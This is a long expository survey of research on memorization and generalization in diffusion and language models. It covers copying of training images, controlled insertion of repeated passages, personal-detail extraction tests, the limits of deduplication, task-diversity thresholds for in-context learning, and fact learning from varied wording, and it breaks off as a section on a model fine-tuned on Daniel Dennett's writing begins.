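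Diffusion models can also write text. They start from a passage in which every token is hidden or random and restore it over many steps, instead of predicting one token after another. Favero and colleagues trained such a model on 64 to 1,024 short passages from Wikipedia, and the onset of copying was again proportional to the number of passages. The copies contained errors that a left-to-right model would be unlikely to make. For example, the model wrote "wareagayndt every people" where a training passage had "war against every people", and an exact-match extraction test would miss this copy.

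Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, replaced some tokens in a sentence with random ones and measured how many tokens were correct after the model restored it. Models trained on little text restored their training sentences perfectly but failed on unseen ones, where they changed even the intact tokens. As the training set grew, models restored training sentences less accurately and unseen ones more accurately, until the two rates were equal. Larger models needed more text to reach that point.

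### Predicting copying from model size

That last result suggests that capacity matters. Buchanan and colleagues turned this idea into a numerical prediction, using artificial data that falls into K clusters. Their model is a list of M centres, each of which can represent a cluster or store a single training example. With N examples, two simple ways to use the list are to store M of the examples exactly and handle the rest badly, or to describe the K clusters and miss the details of every example.

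For clusters with variance s² in d dimensions, the extra training loss, compared with copying everything, is approximately

C · (1 − M/N) · d · s² for storing M examples, and d · s² / (R·s² + 1) for describing the clusters,

where R is the ratio of signal to noise and C is a constant between 1 and 2. Storing more examples lowers the loss until it beats describing the clusters. With s² = 1, C = 1 and R = 4, for instance, the crossover comes at M = 0.8N. Training averages over many noise levels, so the researchers fitted the weight of each level to a set of trained models and tested the prediction on others. It was off by only one or two centres. In these experiments, at least half of a model's output consisted of copies once M reached about four fifths of N, or 160 centres for 200 examples.

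The direction of the effect carries over to real networks, but the four-fifths figure does not, because a real network has no list of centres to count. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, a doctoral thesis by Pham (2026), wider networks kept copying at larger training-set sizes, for both CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches.

### Duplicated pictures

The optimal-denoiser formula counts a picture once for each time it appears, so nine copies of the white pixel and one of the black would multiply white's weight by nine. Duplicates also lack any variation from which a network could learn a broader pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* that training a simple two-layer network can settle on a mixed solution, in which some parameters store the duplicated pictures themselves and the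 others describe the general features of the rest.

They found the same split in a full-size generator trained on CIFAR-10 with a duplicated subset. The distribution of similarity between its output and the training set had two peaks, one for copies of the duplicated pictures and one for new pictures. A single copy rate for the whole model would not show this split. The nearest-neighbour rule that Favero and colleagues used would do worse. It would never count a copy of a duplicated picture, because the nearest and second-nearest training pictures would be the same distance away.

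Zhang and colleagues also found that memorized pictures strongly activated a few of the network's internal units, while new pictures activated many units moderately. A detector based on this difference caught 96% of memorized pictures in Stable Diffusion and 98% in the CIFAR-10 model, with false alarms on 1% of new ones. The CIFAR-10 test was easier than real use because it left out pictures of intermediate similarity.

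### Capacity, stopping time or built-in preferences

Marion and Wu sort the explanations for why generators don't copy into three groups: the network is too small to store its data, training ends too soon, or the network's design favours general patterns.

Capacity alone cannot explain the copying. Networks that eventually produced only copies had made new pictures earlier in the same training run, when they were the same size. Marion and Wu also varied model size from 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger models began to copy sooner, as the capacity explanation would suggest, but they made better pictures before that point. If only the ratio of capacity to data mattered, larger models should have done worse on both measures.

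Bonnaire and colleagues explain copying by both the network's capacity and when training stops. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, the network cannot fit all the sharp detail and will not copy however long it trains. Below that size it can copy, and whether it does depends on when training stops. Buchanan and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation because they studied models with fewer centres than examples. A small fine-tuning set falls well within the range where stopping time matters.

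Neither account explains why the pictures are good before copying starts. In principle, the number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of pixels, yet 100,000 faces were enough. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this to biases built into the network. They found that their denoisers represent a picture as a sum of wave-like patterns that follow its outlines, which suits photographs. To check that this came from the network and not the photographs, they trained networks on artificial pictures poorly suited to such patterns. The networks still used the patterns, and denoised less well than they could have.

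Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large generators rarely copy because copying begins later in training in proportion to the amount of data, until no realistic training run reaches it. This explanation is convincing for large collections without duplicates, but what a network learns before copying begins is much less clear. In their CIFAR-10 runs, picture quality improved, got worse and improved again, whether measured against training or test photographs. They tried to trace this to different noise levels but found no pattern, and similar runs on the larger ImageNet collection did not show the same fluctuation.

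## Repeated passages inserted into pretraining data

Repeating a passage in the training data makes a language model more likely to reproduce it, just as repeating a picture makes an image generator more likely to copy it. In an early test in 2019, according to Arnold, Carlini, Liu and colleagues inserted made-up sequences, called canaries, into a model's training data and measured how well the model predicted them.

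In 2022, several papers examined repetition in natural text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents and exact repeats of 50 tokens or more from large text collections. This deduplication produced models that were as good or better with less computation. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel recommended it to protect privacy. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that extraction of training text rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Deduplication is now common. The makers of two open text collections, RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400, applied the 50-token rule (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, *Mosaic Memory*, 2024).

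Researchers who study finished models can't choose which passages are repeated in the training data. Text that people copy a lot, such as licences and privacy policies, also tends to be easy to predict, so a model may recite it because of the copies, the predictable wording or both. Arnold dealt with part of this problem by comparing simple and complex passages with similar numbers of copies. But he counted only exact copies, and such counts can be far too low. Shilov and colleagues found that a tenth of duplicated sequences in the Pile, the collection Arnold's passages came from, had as many near-copies as exact copies, which doubles the number of times they occur.

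### How Hubble works

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided the problem by setting the number of copies themselves. They trained models with one billion or eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text with extra passages inserted. The models are small by current standards but much larger than those in most controlled experiments on memorization.

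The inserted texts included 1,000-character passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and questions from standard tests of language models. The researchers randomly assigned each text to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (some smaller sets used fewer distinct counts). They inserted each copy as a complete document between two ordinary ones. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped heavily with the texts. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training collection and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not harm the models' general abilities.

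Random assignment matters because each passage has only one copy count in a given training run. Let Yᵢ(c) be the model's loss on passage i if the training data contains c copies of it. The effect of 16 copies is Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(16), but researchers can observe only one of the two terms in any one run, so they have to compare different passages.

Suppose that, without any copies, legal boilerplate has a loss of 1.5 and fiction a loss of 3.5, and that 16 copies lower either by 0.5. If all the repeated passages on the web are boilerplate and all the unrepeated ones are fiction, subtracting the repeated passages' loss from the unrepeated passages' loss gives 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, five times the true effect. If researchers instead choose the number of copies at random, each group contains about the same mix. With half of each kind, the difference is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5, the true effect. Random assignment also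 keeps near-copies that the researchers failed to delete from biasing the comparison, since these are as likely to match a text in one group as in another.

There are two baselines for measuring memorization of an inserted text: the same model's predictions on the zero-copy texts, and the standard model's predictions on the inserted text. They can give different results. Models with insertions predicted even the zero-copy biographies better than the standard models did, because all the biographies follow one template. Using the zero-copy biographies as the baseline therefore avoids counting knowledge of the template as memorization of a person.

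This baseline fails if the zero-copy texts overlap with the inserted ones, as happened with ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with missing words. Many ELLie questions share their first sentence. Standard models got almost none of the questions right, while models trained with insertions got more than half right, even among the zero-copy questions. Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use ELLie to study the effect of corpus size.

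### How many copies it takes

The table gives the results of a membership test based on loss. It shows how often a model's loss was lower on an inserted passage than on one that was never inserted, for randomly chosen pairs from little-read books. Chance is 0.50. The models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of the inserted passage | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 8 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
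| With insertions, 1 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| With insertions, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard model trained on none of these passages, so its scores show how much the numbers vary by chance. Compared with that variation, a single copy had no clear effect on the scores of either of the other models. The larger model, which has eight times the parameters of the smaller one, needed 16 copies to reach the score that the smaller one reached with 64. The biographies gave a similar result, with the larger model scoring 0.90 at 16 copies and the smaller one 0.93 at 64.

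Model depth and book popularity had only small effects on memorization. Among models with about 1.2 billion parameters, one with 32 layers memorized slightly more than one with 16, and one with 8 memorized slightly less. Wei and colleagues had expected models to memorize passages from popular books more readily, since other web pages are more likely to discuss them. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one.

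The number of copies needed also depends on what counts as memorized. The larger model trained on 100 billion tokens had measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages after 4 copies. When the researchers gave it 50 tokens and checked whether it continued with the exact next 100, a difference appeared only at 16 copies. An exact match is harder to reach because every token has to be right. If a model's top choice has a 95% chance of being correct for each token, independently of the others, it completes about 0.6% of such passages (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 99%, it completes about 37%.

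Even two tests of the same kind can give conflicting results. An attack that focuses on the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability did better than plain loss on the book passages with 16 copies (0.81 against 0.73 for the larger model), but worse on those with 256 (0.95 against 1.00). Someone who used only the first attack might underestimate how well the model had memorized some of the most repeated passages. Wei and colleagues warn that numerical measures are unlikely to be useful on their own in copyright disputes.

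### Corpus size and timing

For nearly every kind of text, the same number of copies led to less memorization in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. A text with 16 copies came up about once every 3,000 parameter updates in the shorter run, which had 48,000 updates, and once every 14,900 in the longer run, which had 238,500. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution and conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

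The experiment shows that the number of copies alone doesn't determine memorization. It is weaker evidence that relative frequency determines it, because the longer run also gave the model more time to forget each copy and more other text to learn from. With only two corpus sizes, it is hard to tell whether five times the data exactly offsets the effect of five times the copies.

To study timing, the researchers trained six more one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during only one half or quarter of each run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of them than a model trained with the copies spread over the whole run. Measurements every 2,000 updates explain the difference by showing that memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while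 the copies were arriving, peaked once the last had arrived and then declined.

The late texts did best even though each update changed the model less by then. The learning rate, which scales the updates, had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by the start of the last quarter of training and kept falling. Smaller updates store less of each new copy but also disturb less of what the model has already stored, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recency.

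Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data and placing it early in training. Early placement is the less convincing advice, since a developer who can identify sensitive text well enough to move it can often just delete it. It makes more sense for text that a model should learn from but not recite, such as licensed news articles. The researchers tested early placement only on their smaller model, and they describe their basic tests as lower bounds on memorization, so some of the "forgotten" text may still be recoverable.

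Fine-tuning does the opposite of both recommendations, because its data comes last and is mixed with little other data. Even a passage inserted 256 times into 100 billion tokens recurs only about once every 390 million tokens, whereas every passage recurs once every three million tokens when a model is trained for several epochs on three million tokens of one philosopher's writing.

### Recovering personal details

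Wei and colleagues use the invented biographies to test how much an attacker must already know to extract more information from a model. One describes Dora Sloan, an American born in Phoenix on May 15, 1968, who attended St. John's College and is a competitive diver. Her biography ends with an email address and a random 32-character identifier. In the easiest attack, the prompt contains everything except one detail, such as her university, and the attacker compares the probabilities the model assigns to ten candidates. Harder attacks supply only the text before the missing detail, only her name and nationality, or only her name. The attacker may also have to get the model to write the answer without any candidates.

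Attacks on the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens succeeded close to 100% of the time when the training data contained just 16 copies of a biography and the prompt included most of it, but much less often when the prompt included only the name. Real court records from the European Court of Human Rights were similarly vulnerable when the prompt contained the preceding text. The greatest danger therefore comes from someone who already knows a lot about a person, such as a former employer with an old CV.

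Some details were easier to recover than others, and not every correct answer came from memory. Even standard models could often guess a nationality from a name. The identifier is a better test of memory because its 32 random hexadecimal characters allow about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The models could reproduce it when given the rest of the biography, so they must have stored it, but they wrote a generic sentence when given only the name. The attacks recovered email addresses well with every type of prompt, perhaps in part because an address like dora@gmail.com contains the person's name. Occupations were harder to recover, and models given only the name and nationality picked the right one less than half the time, even after training on many copies of the biography.

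The researchers used chat logs to test whether a model could connect a person to facts that the training data only implied. Each log contained a conversation under a random username, and the researchers kept a separate description of the person's character out of the training data. Given the username, the models did little better than chance at choosing the right description from ten. When given the description and asked for the username, the larger model was right 34% of the time for chats inserted 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. The better the models had memorized the chats, the lower the probability they assigned to the descriptions, so memorizing a conversation word for word did not mean that a model had learned what the person was like.

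### Paraphrased biographies and leaked test questions

Wei and colleagues also trained models on different paraphrases of each biography, all containing the same facts, instead of exact copies. When the prompt contained everything but the missing detail, the larger model chose correctly 89% of the time after training on paraphrases, compared with 100% after exact copies. When the prompt contained only the name, training on paraphrases gave better results at high copy counts. Varied wording had made the facts less dependent on the text around them, an effect that also matters for learning new tasks. However, the smaller model could not write out the details after training on paraphrases.

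The results for test questions were less encouraging, because the models stored answers without getting better at the task. On three of the tests, models trained on 100 billion tokens answered a question more accurately when just one copy of it had been inserted. Their accuracy on questions from the same tests that had not been inserted mostly stayed the same or fell, with small gains on one test of factual knowledge and, in some settings, on another test.

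WinoGrande, a test of common sense, shows this most clearly. Its questions come in pairs with opposite answers, such as the made-up pair "Ana lent Beth an umbrella because ___ had forgotten hers" and "Ana lent Beth an umbrella because ___ had a spare." The researchers inserted only one question from each pair. The models did worse on the other question than on questions from pairs they had never seen, as one would expect if they were repeating the memorized name instead of working out the answer.

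Changing the format had a similar effect. The researchers inserted some questions as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. The models did worse on inserted questions tested in the other format than on unseen questions. For questions inserted as multiple choice, accuracy on the sentence version fell as the number of copies rose.

Paraphrasing did not solve this problem. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, answered the original questions no better than chance. This may partly be because the models were weak. The standard eight-billion-parameter model scored 28% on MMLU when trained on 100 billion tokens and 54% when trained on 500 billion, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can barely handle the format has little ability to apply what it learned from a reworded question, so the result may not hold for stronger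 models.

### Near-copies and the limits of deduplication

Much of the repetition in real data is inexact. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They generated sequences of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide whether to insert each one. Each inserted sequence went into a book once in its original form and nine times with changes. After training a model further on 100 such books, they tested how well a membership attack could tell the inserted originals from the sequences left out. They then worked out how many exact copies would have given the same score. If nine altered copies raise the score as much as six exact ones, for example, each counts as two thirds of an exact copy.

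| Change to each copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 15 of 100 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

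These figures are for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, and three other small models gave similar results for replaced tokens. The model could evidently connect pieces of a sequence despite the noise between them. When the researchers scattered the 20-token pieces separately through the training data, a full set of pieces had only 0.48 times the effect of an exact copy.

Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random contributed more to memorization than any of the paraphrases, even though such replacements can turn a sentence into nonsense. The paraphrases that contributed most were those that reused the most four-token runs from the original. Models in Hubble learned facts very well from paraphrased biographies, but Wei and colleagues tested recall of those facts, while Shilov and colleagues tested whether the model had memorized a particular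 wording. Paraphrases can teach a model someone's birthplace without making it reproduce any one sentence about them.

Removing exact repeats therefore leaves many near-copies in the data. The 50-token rule fails to match two 100-token passages that differ only at the 34th and 67th tokens, because the longest run they share is 33 tokens. Shilov and colleagues looked for such cases in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, but it still contained over 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies each. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 copies each and searched 5% of the collection for near-copies. From this they estimated that the average sequence had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 token changes in the whole collection, and more than 20,000 within 50. Many come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles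 on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

Applying the 50-token rule to these sequences would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 changes of each. At that distance, a near-copy counts for at least 0.3 of an exact copy, so the 2,500 would equal about 750 exact copies. This estimate assumes that values measured with ten copies hold for thousands, which is doubtful because more copies of a passage have little effect once a model has memorized it. The sequences were also chosen for being highly repetitive, so most text will have far fewer near-copies.

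A 20-token rule would remove more of the near-copies, but it would also remove more useful text and could leave gaps in the middle of documents. Comparing passages by the number of changed tokens would be more precise but would take far more computation. No method based on wording would protect a person whose address appears on dozens of differently worded pages, because every page would pass the filter. Together, those pages could teach the model the address in a form that is easier to ask for than one repeated sentence.

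## How many different tasks a model needs before it generalizes

A model can memorize tasks, not just passages or pictures. Given the prompt "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →", a capable language model will continue with "maison", although the prompt never mentions French. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The model may have learned a general method for inferring rules, or it may only recognize a task from its training data, which certainly included translation into French. To tell which, researchers need to test the model on tasks it has never seen, and they can guarantee that a task is new only if they control the training.

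Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a list of eight numbers, w. A training sequence contained up to 16 pairs, each with an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and an answer y. The answer was w·x (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) plus random noise. The researchers fixed the set of tasks in advance but drew fresh inputs and noise for every sequence. No sequence came up twice, so a model could memorize only the tasks. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict each answer from the pairs before it, then tested them on tasks outside the set.

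### An example with two slopes

In the simplest version, a task is the slope of a line. Suppose the only training tasks are the slopes +1 and −1, the noise has variance σ² = 0.25, and the prompt shows one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

A memorizing predictor averages the stored slopes, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. The weight of slope w is proportional to exp(−(y − wx)² / 2σ²), which is 0.607 for +1 and 0.011 for −1. The estimate is therefore (0.607 − 0.011) / (0.607 + 0.011), or 0.96. The best image denoiser uses the same formula, but averages training pictures instead of slopes.

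A generalizing predictor allows any slope, on the assumption that slopes follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The best estimate of the slope is then the ridge regression estimate, Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). For this prompt, it is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4.

The table shows how the estimates change with more pairs, all at x = 1 and, for simplicity, without noise in the answers.

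| Pairs in the prompt | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope 0.5, memorizing predictor | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True slope 0.5, generalizing predictor | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| True slope 1, memorizing predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True slope 1, generalizing predictor | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

When the true slope is new, more examples only make the memorizing predictor converge on a wrong slope. It predicts better than one that generalizes if the slope is one of the training tasks, especially when the prompt is short. Because every training example comes from one of those tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. A model that generalizes therefore hasn't fit its training data perfectly, which is also true of image generators.

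### The threshold

Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, the transformers' predictions moved toward those of ridge regression.

To locate a threshold, the researchers kept the tasks fixed and gave the model more sequences for each. The threshold fell between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra data moved the model toward the memorizing predictor and made it worse at new tasks. Above it, the extra data moved the model toward ridge regression. A model trained on 32,768 tasks had seen each one in about 3,900 sequences.

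The new tasks were not simply close to old ones. Spread over eight dimensions, 32,768 tasks amount to fewer than four values per dimension, and a predictor that had memorized all of them still did clearly worse on new tasks than the transformer. Doubling the number of dimensions only roughly doubled the threshold, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

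The threshold depends on the model as well as the data. A smaller transformer needed only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, and making that model deeper or wider raised the number. Weight decay, which pushes parameters toward zero during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

These experiments held the total number of sequences constant while varying the number of tasks, which separates the effect of task diversity from that of dataset size. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) did the same with simpler learners and a total of 1.2 million prompts. As the number of tasks rose from 24 to 192, the gap between performance on training tasks and new tasks narrowed, even though each task had fewer prompts.

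Some studies don't separate the number of tasks from the amount of data. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) analyses a one-layer model whose training and test loss can be calculated exactly at every moment of training. With 10 training prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the test loss rose. With 100, both fell. But each prompt has its own task, so the improvement could come from more data or from more diverse tasks. In a version with 100 parameters and no weight decay, the gap between test and training loss peaked near 100 prompts, much like the linear regression in Nakkiran's double-descent example.

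### Generalization that fades

Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues found that models only came closer to ridge regression as training went on. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern in one task, where models estimated the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. Even when trained on many different urns, the models slowly drifted toward the memorizing predictor. With intermediate numbers of urns, they generalized at first and then stopped generalizing, a pattern known as transient generalization.

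Wurgaft and colleagues explain both the threshold and the fading by a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it takes longer to describe because it has to list every task. Their formula for the balance after N training steps is

η = γ · N^(1−α) · (L_gen − L_mem) − log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and K is its complexity, estimated by compressing its code and data with standard compression programs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained models. The model's output is a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, with weight 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing one. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model generalizes. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's lower loss counts for more, and the two predictors have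 equal weight when η = 0.

Adding tasks delays this crossover because the memorizing predictor has a longer list of tasks to store and a smaller advantage in loss, since with enough tasks the two predictors give nearly the same answers. The delay also grows faster than the ratio of complexity to advantage. If α were 0.5, doubling that ratio would make the crossover take four times as long. A model could therefore appear to generalize permanently only because its training stopped before the crossover.

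With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the outputs of transformers on linear regression with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also accounts for the finding that wider models memorized more, because they have a smaller penalty on complexity. Its main weakness is that it assumes a program's compressed size indicates how hard the program is for a transformer to implement. The formula was also tested in settings where two predictors explain nearly all of the models' behavior.

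*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found evidence of two thresholds. The tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A network can generalize by estimating these probabilities from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt. A network that has memorized the training chains instead identifies which one produced the sequence and retrieves its stored table, which takes fewer observations.

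Below about 94 chains, the networks memorized and never fully generalized. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between two circuits (groups of components inside the network), one that generalizes and one that memorizes. The generalizing circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. When they slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit alone, the threshold roughly doubled. When they helped memorization by identifying the current chain in the network's input, the threshold rose tenfold.

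Networks trained on more than 94 chains generalized first and memorized later. The delay grew steeply with the number of chains, and the fitted curve becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Beyond that number, Gibson and colleagues expect generalization to last indefinitely, because the network can't store and retrieve that many tables. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the networks memorized, gives about 5,000. Both numbers are extrapolations, and the researchers acknowledge that the training loss was still slowly falling.

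If this picture is right, Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues could both be correct, about different ranges of task diversity. It also resembles Bonnaire and colleagues' account of image generators, in which stopping time matters only when the network has enough capacity to memorize its training data.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains generalization without competition between the two solutions. It derives the generalizing solution as an approximation to a simplified version of the memorizing one, so a model generalizes for a while as it learns to memorize. On this view, generalization is underfitting, and longer training removes it. Raventós and colleagues had considered underfitting and trained for four times as long without moving the threshold, but that may not be long enough if the delay grows as fast as Wurgaft and colleagues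 calculate. The Markov-chain experiments are better evidence against a single path, at least for that task, because the two circuits work differently and slowing one changed the outcome.

### Many tasks of the same kind

A large number of tasks can still be narrow, like the 10,000 recipes that were all for scones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the number of tasks and their spread separately. They again used linear regression, but each task was a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole, and the angle from the pole to the cap's edge set the spread.

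The results depended on the number of training tasks and the width of the spherical cap they were drawn from. With few tasks, a model failed on all new ones. With many tasks from a small cap, it solved new tasks from that cap but failed on tasks outside it. With many tasks from a cap wider than about 120°, it solved new tasks anywhere on the sphere, including near the opposite pole. With noise in the answers, this threshold rose to about 135°.

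The change came at about 120° even in three dimensions, where a cap of that size covers only 75% of the sphere. In ten dimensions such a cap covers about 94%, which on its own would make the result less impressive. The angle didn't depend on the number of layers either. The threshold for the number of tasks, by contrast, rose with dimension and, for small models, with depth.

With short prompts, models trained on a small cap beat ordinary regression on tasks from that cap because they needed fewer examples to find the answer. A developer who is sure that a model will only be used on such tasks might reasonably prefer a specialized one.

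### Facts seen in only one wording

For factual knowledge, diversity matters in how the training text presents each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and asked the same questions about the other half.

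The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Whether they could answer questions depended on how the biographies varied:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
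| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

More capacity did not help. A model with nearly 7,000 parameters per person, trained for 1,350 epochs on one biography each, also failed.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on only one version of each biography, a classifier applied just after the person's name identified the employer about 1% of the time, no better than guessing. Just before the employer's name was due, it was almost always right. The model had evidently tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birthday and university, instead of to the person. A question supplies only the name, so it doesn't trigger the stored fact. When the model had trained on five reordered wordings,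 nearly all the facts were readable straight after the name. Birth dates were a partial exception because they always came first in the fixed order, and the classifier got 33% of them right even when the model had seen a single version.

This is also a likely reason why Hubble's larger models were better at recalling details from a name alone after training on paraphrased biographies. When only some of the invented people had varied biographies, the models also answered more questions correctly about those who had just one. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training from the start had a similar effect, and the models answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly after training on a single version of each biography.

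### Making rote-learned facts usable

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning is often too late to repair facts learned in one form. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case where a small amount of later training was enough. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained open model, memorize 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as who is whose mother. Each training text was two names with a meaningless token between them, and every fact about the same relation used the same token. After 20 epochs, the model answered 36% of ordinary prompts about these facts correctly.

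The researchers then trained the model for one more epoch on 50 of the facts in each relation, using one ordinary prompt such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Its average accuracy on prompts with other wordings rose to 76%. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved. This training worked better after more rote learning. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35% when the training followed three epochs of memorization and 98% when it followed 20. After 20 epochs of memorization, training on even a single fact with a single prompt raised accuracy to 76%.

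The two results probably conflict less than they appear to. In the rote-learning texts, the answer comes directly after the name and the token, so the model can only tie the answer to those. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model has to store a fact this way to answer questions about it. The later training then only has to teach the model what the token means. When Wu and colleagues left the token out and used bare pairs of names, the method failed. Pretraining is a less convincing explanation for the difference, since Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group confirmed their findings on a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

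How much variety a model needs also depends on how it has to use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Repetition was enough for the model to recall the fact and answer reworded questions, but not to apply the fact or combine it with others, and more repetition didn't consistently help. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on questions that required combining two memorized facts reached only 36%, compared with 95% when both facts were in the prompt.

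### From small models to large ones

The thresholds of 94, 7,000 or 32,768 tasks can't be applied to a large language model. They vary with the model and the kind of task, and, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to count the tasks in a web-scale collection. Counting is hard even for a deliberately assembled set. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted tasks as distinct if their descriptions differed enough by an automatic measure of similarity. But the similarity of two descriptions doesn't reliably show whether the tasks require the same skill. Three people who judged 500 pairs of tasks agreed well but far from perfectly, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

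There is also little evidence so far that in-context learning fades during large-scale pretraining. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined saved copies of two OLMo 2 models, with one and seven billion parameters, from early in training to about four trillion tokens. At every stage, the models could copy a label that recurs in the prompt. But copying is much simpler than inferring a new rule, and the smaller model never learned the harder task in the same experiment, so the result is weak evidence about whether more demanding kinds of in-context learning would last.

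The finding about wording is easier to apply because researchers can directly count and vary the versions of a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) presents invented facts in 200 to 300 short documents per subject in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, and cites Allen-Zhu and Li as the reason. Five versions were enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, but the biographies it used were far more uniform than ordinary text.

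## Models fine-tuned to write like one person

One person's collected works are narrow in voice and subject, but the author usually words some ideas in several ways. A philosopher may defend the same view in thirty articles and use the same turns of phrase on nearly every page, but mention a particular event only once. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that varied repetition helps a model learn. If so, a model fine-tuned on one author should pick up style most easily, opinions less reliably and facts mentioned only once hardly at all.

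### The Dennett model

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of Daniel Dennett's works, using files he supplied. The 15 books and 269 articles came to about three million tokens, which the researchers cut into 1,828 segments. Training ran for four epochs with empty prompts, which trained the model only to produce Dennett's text.

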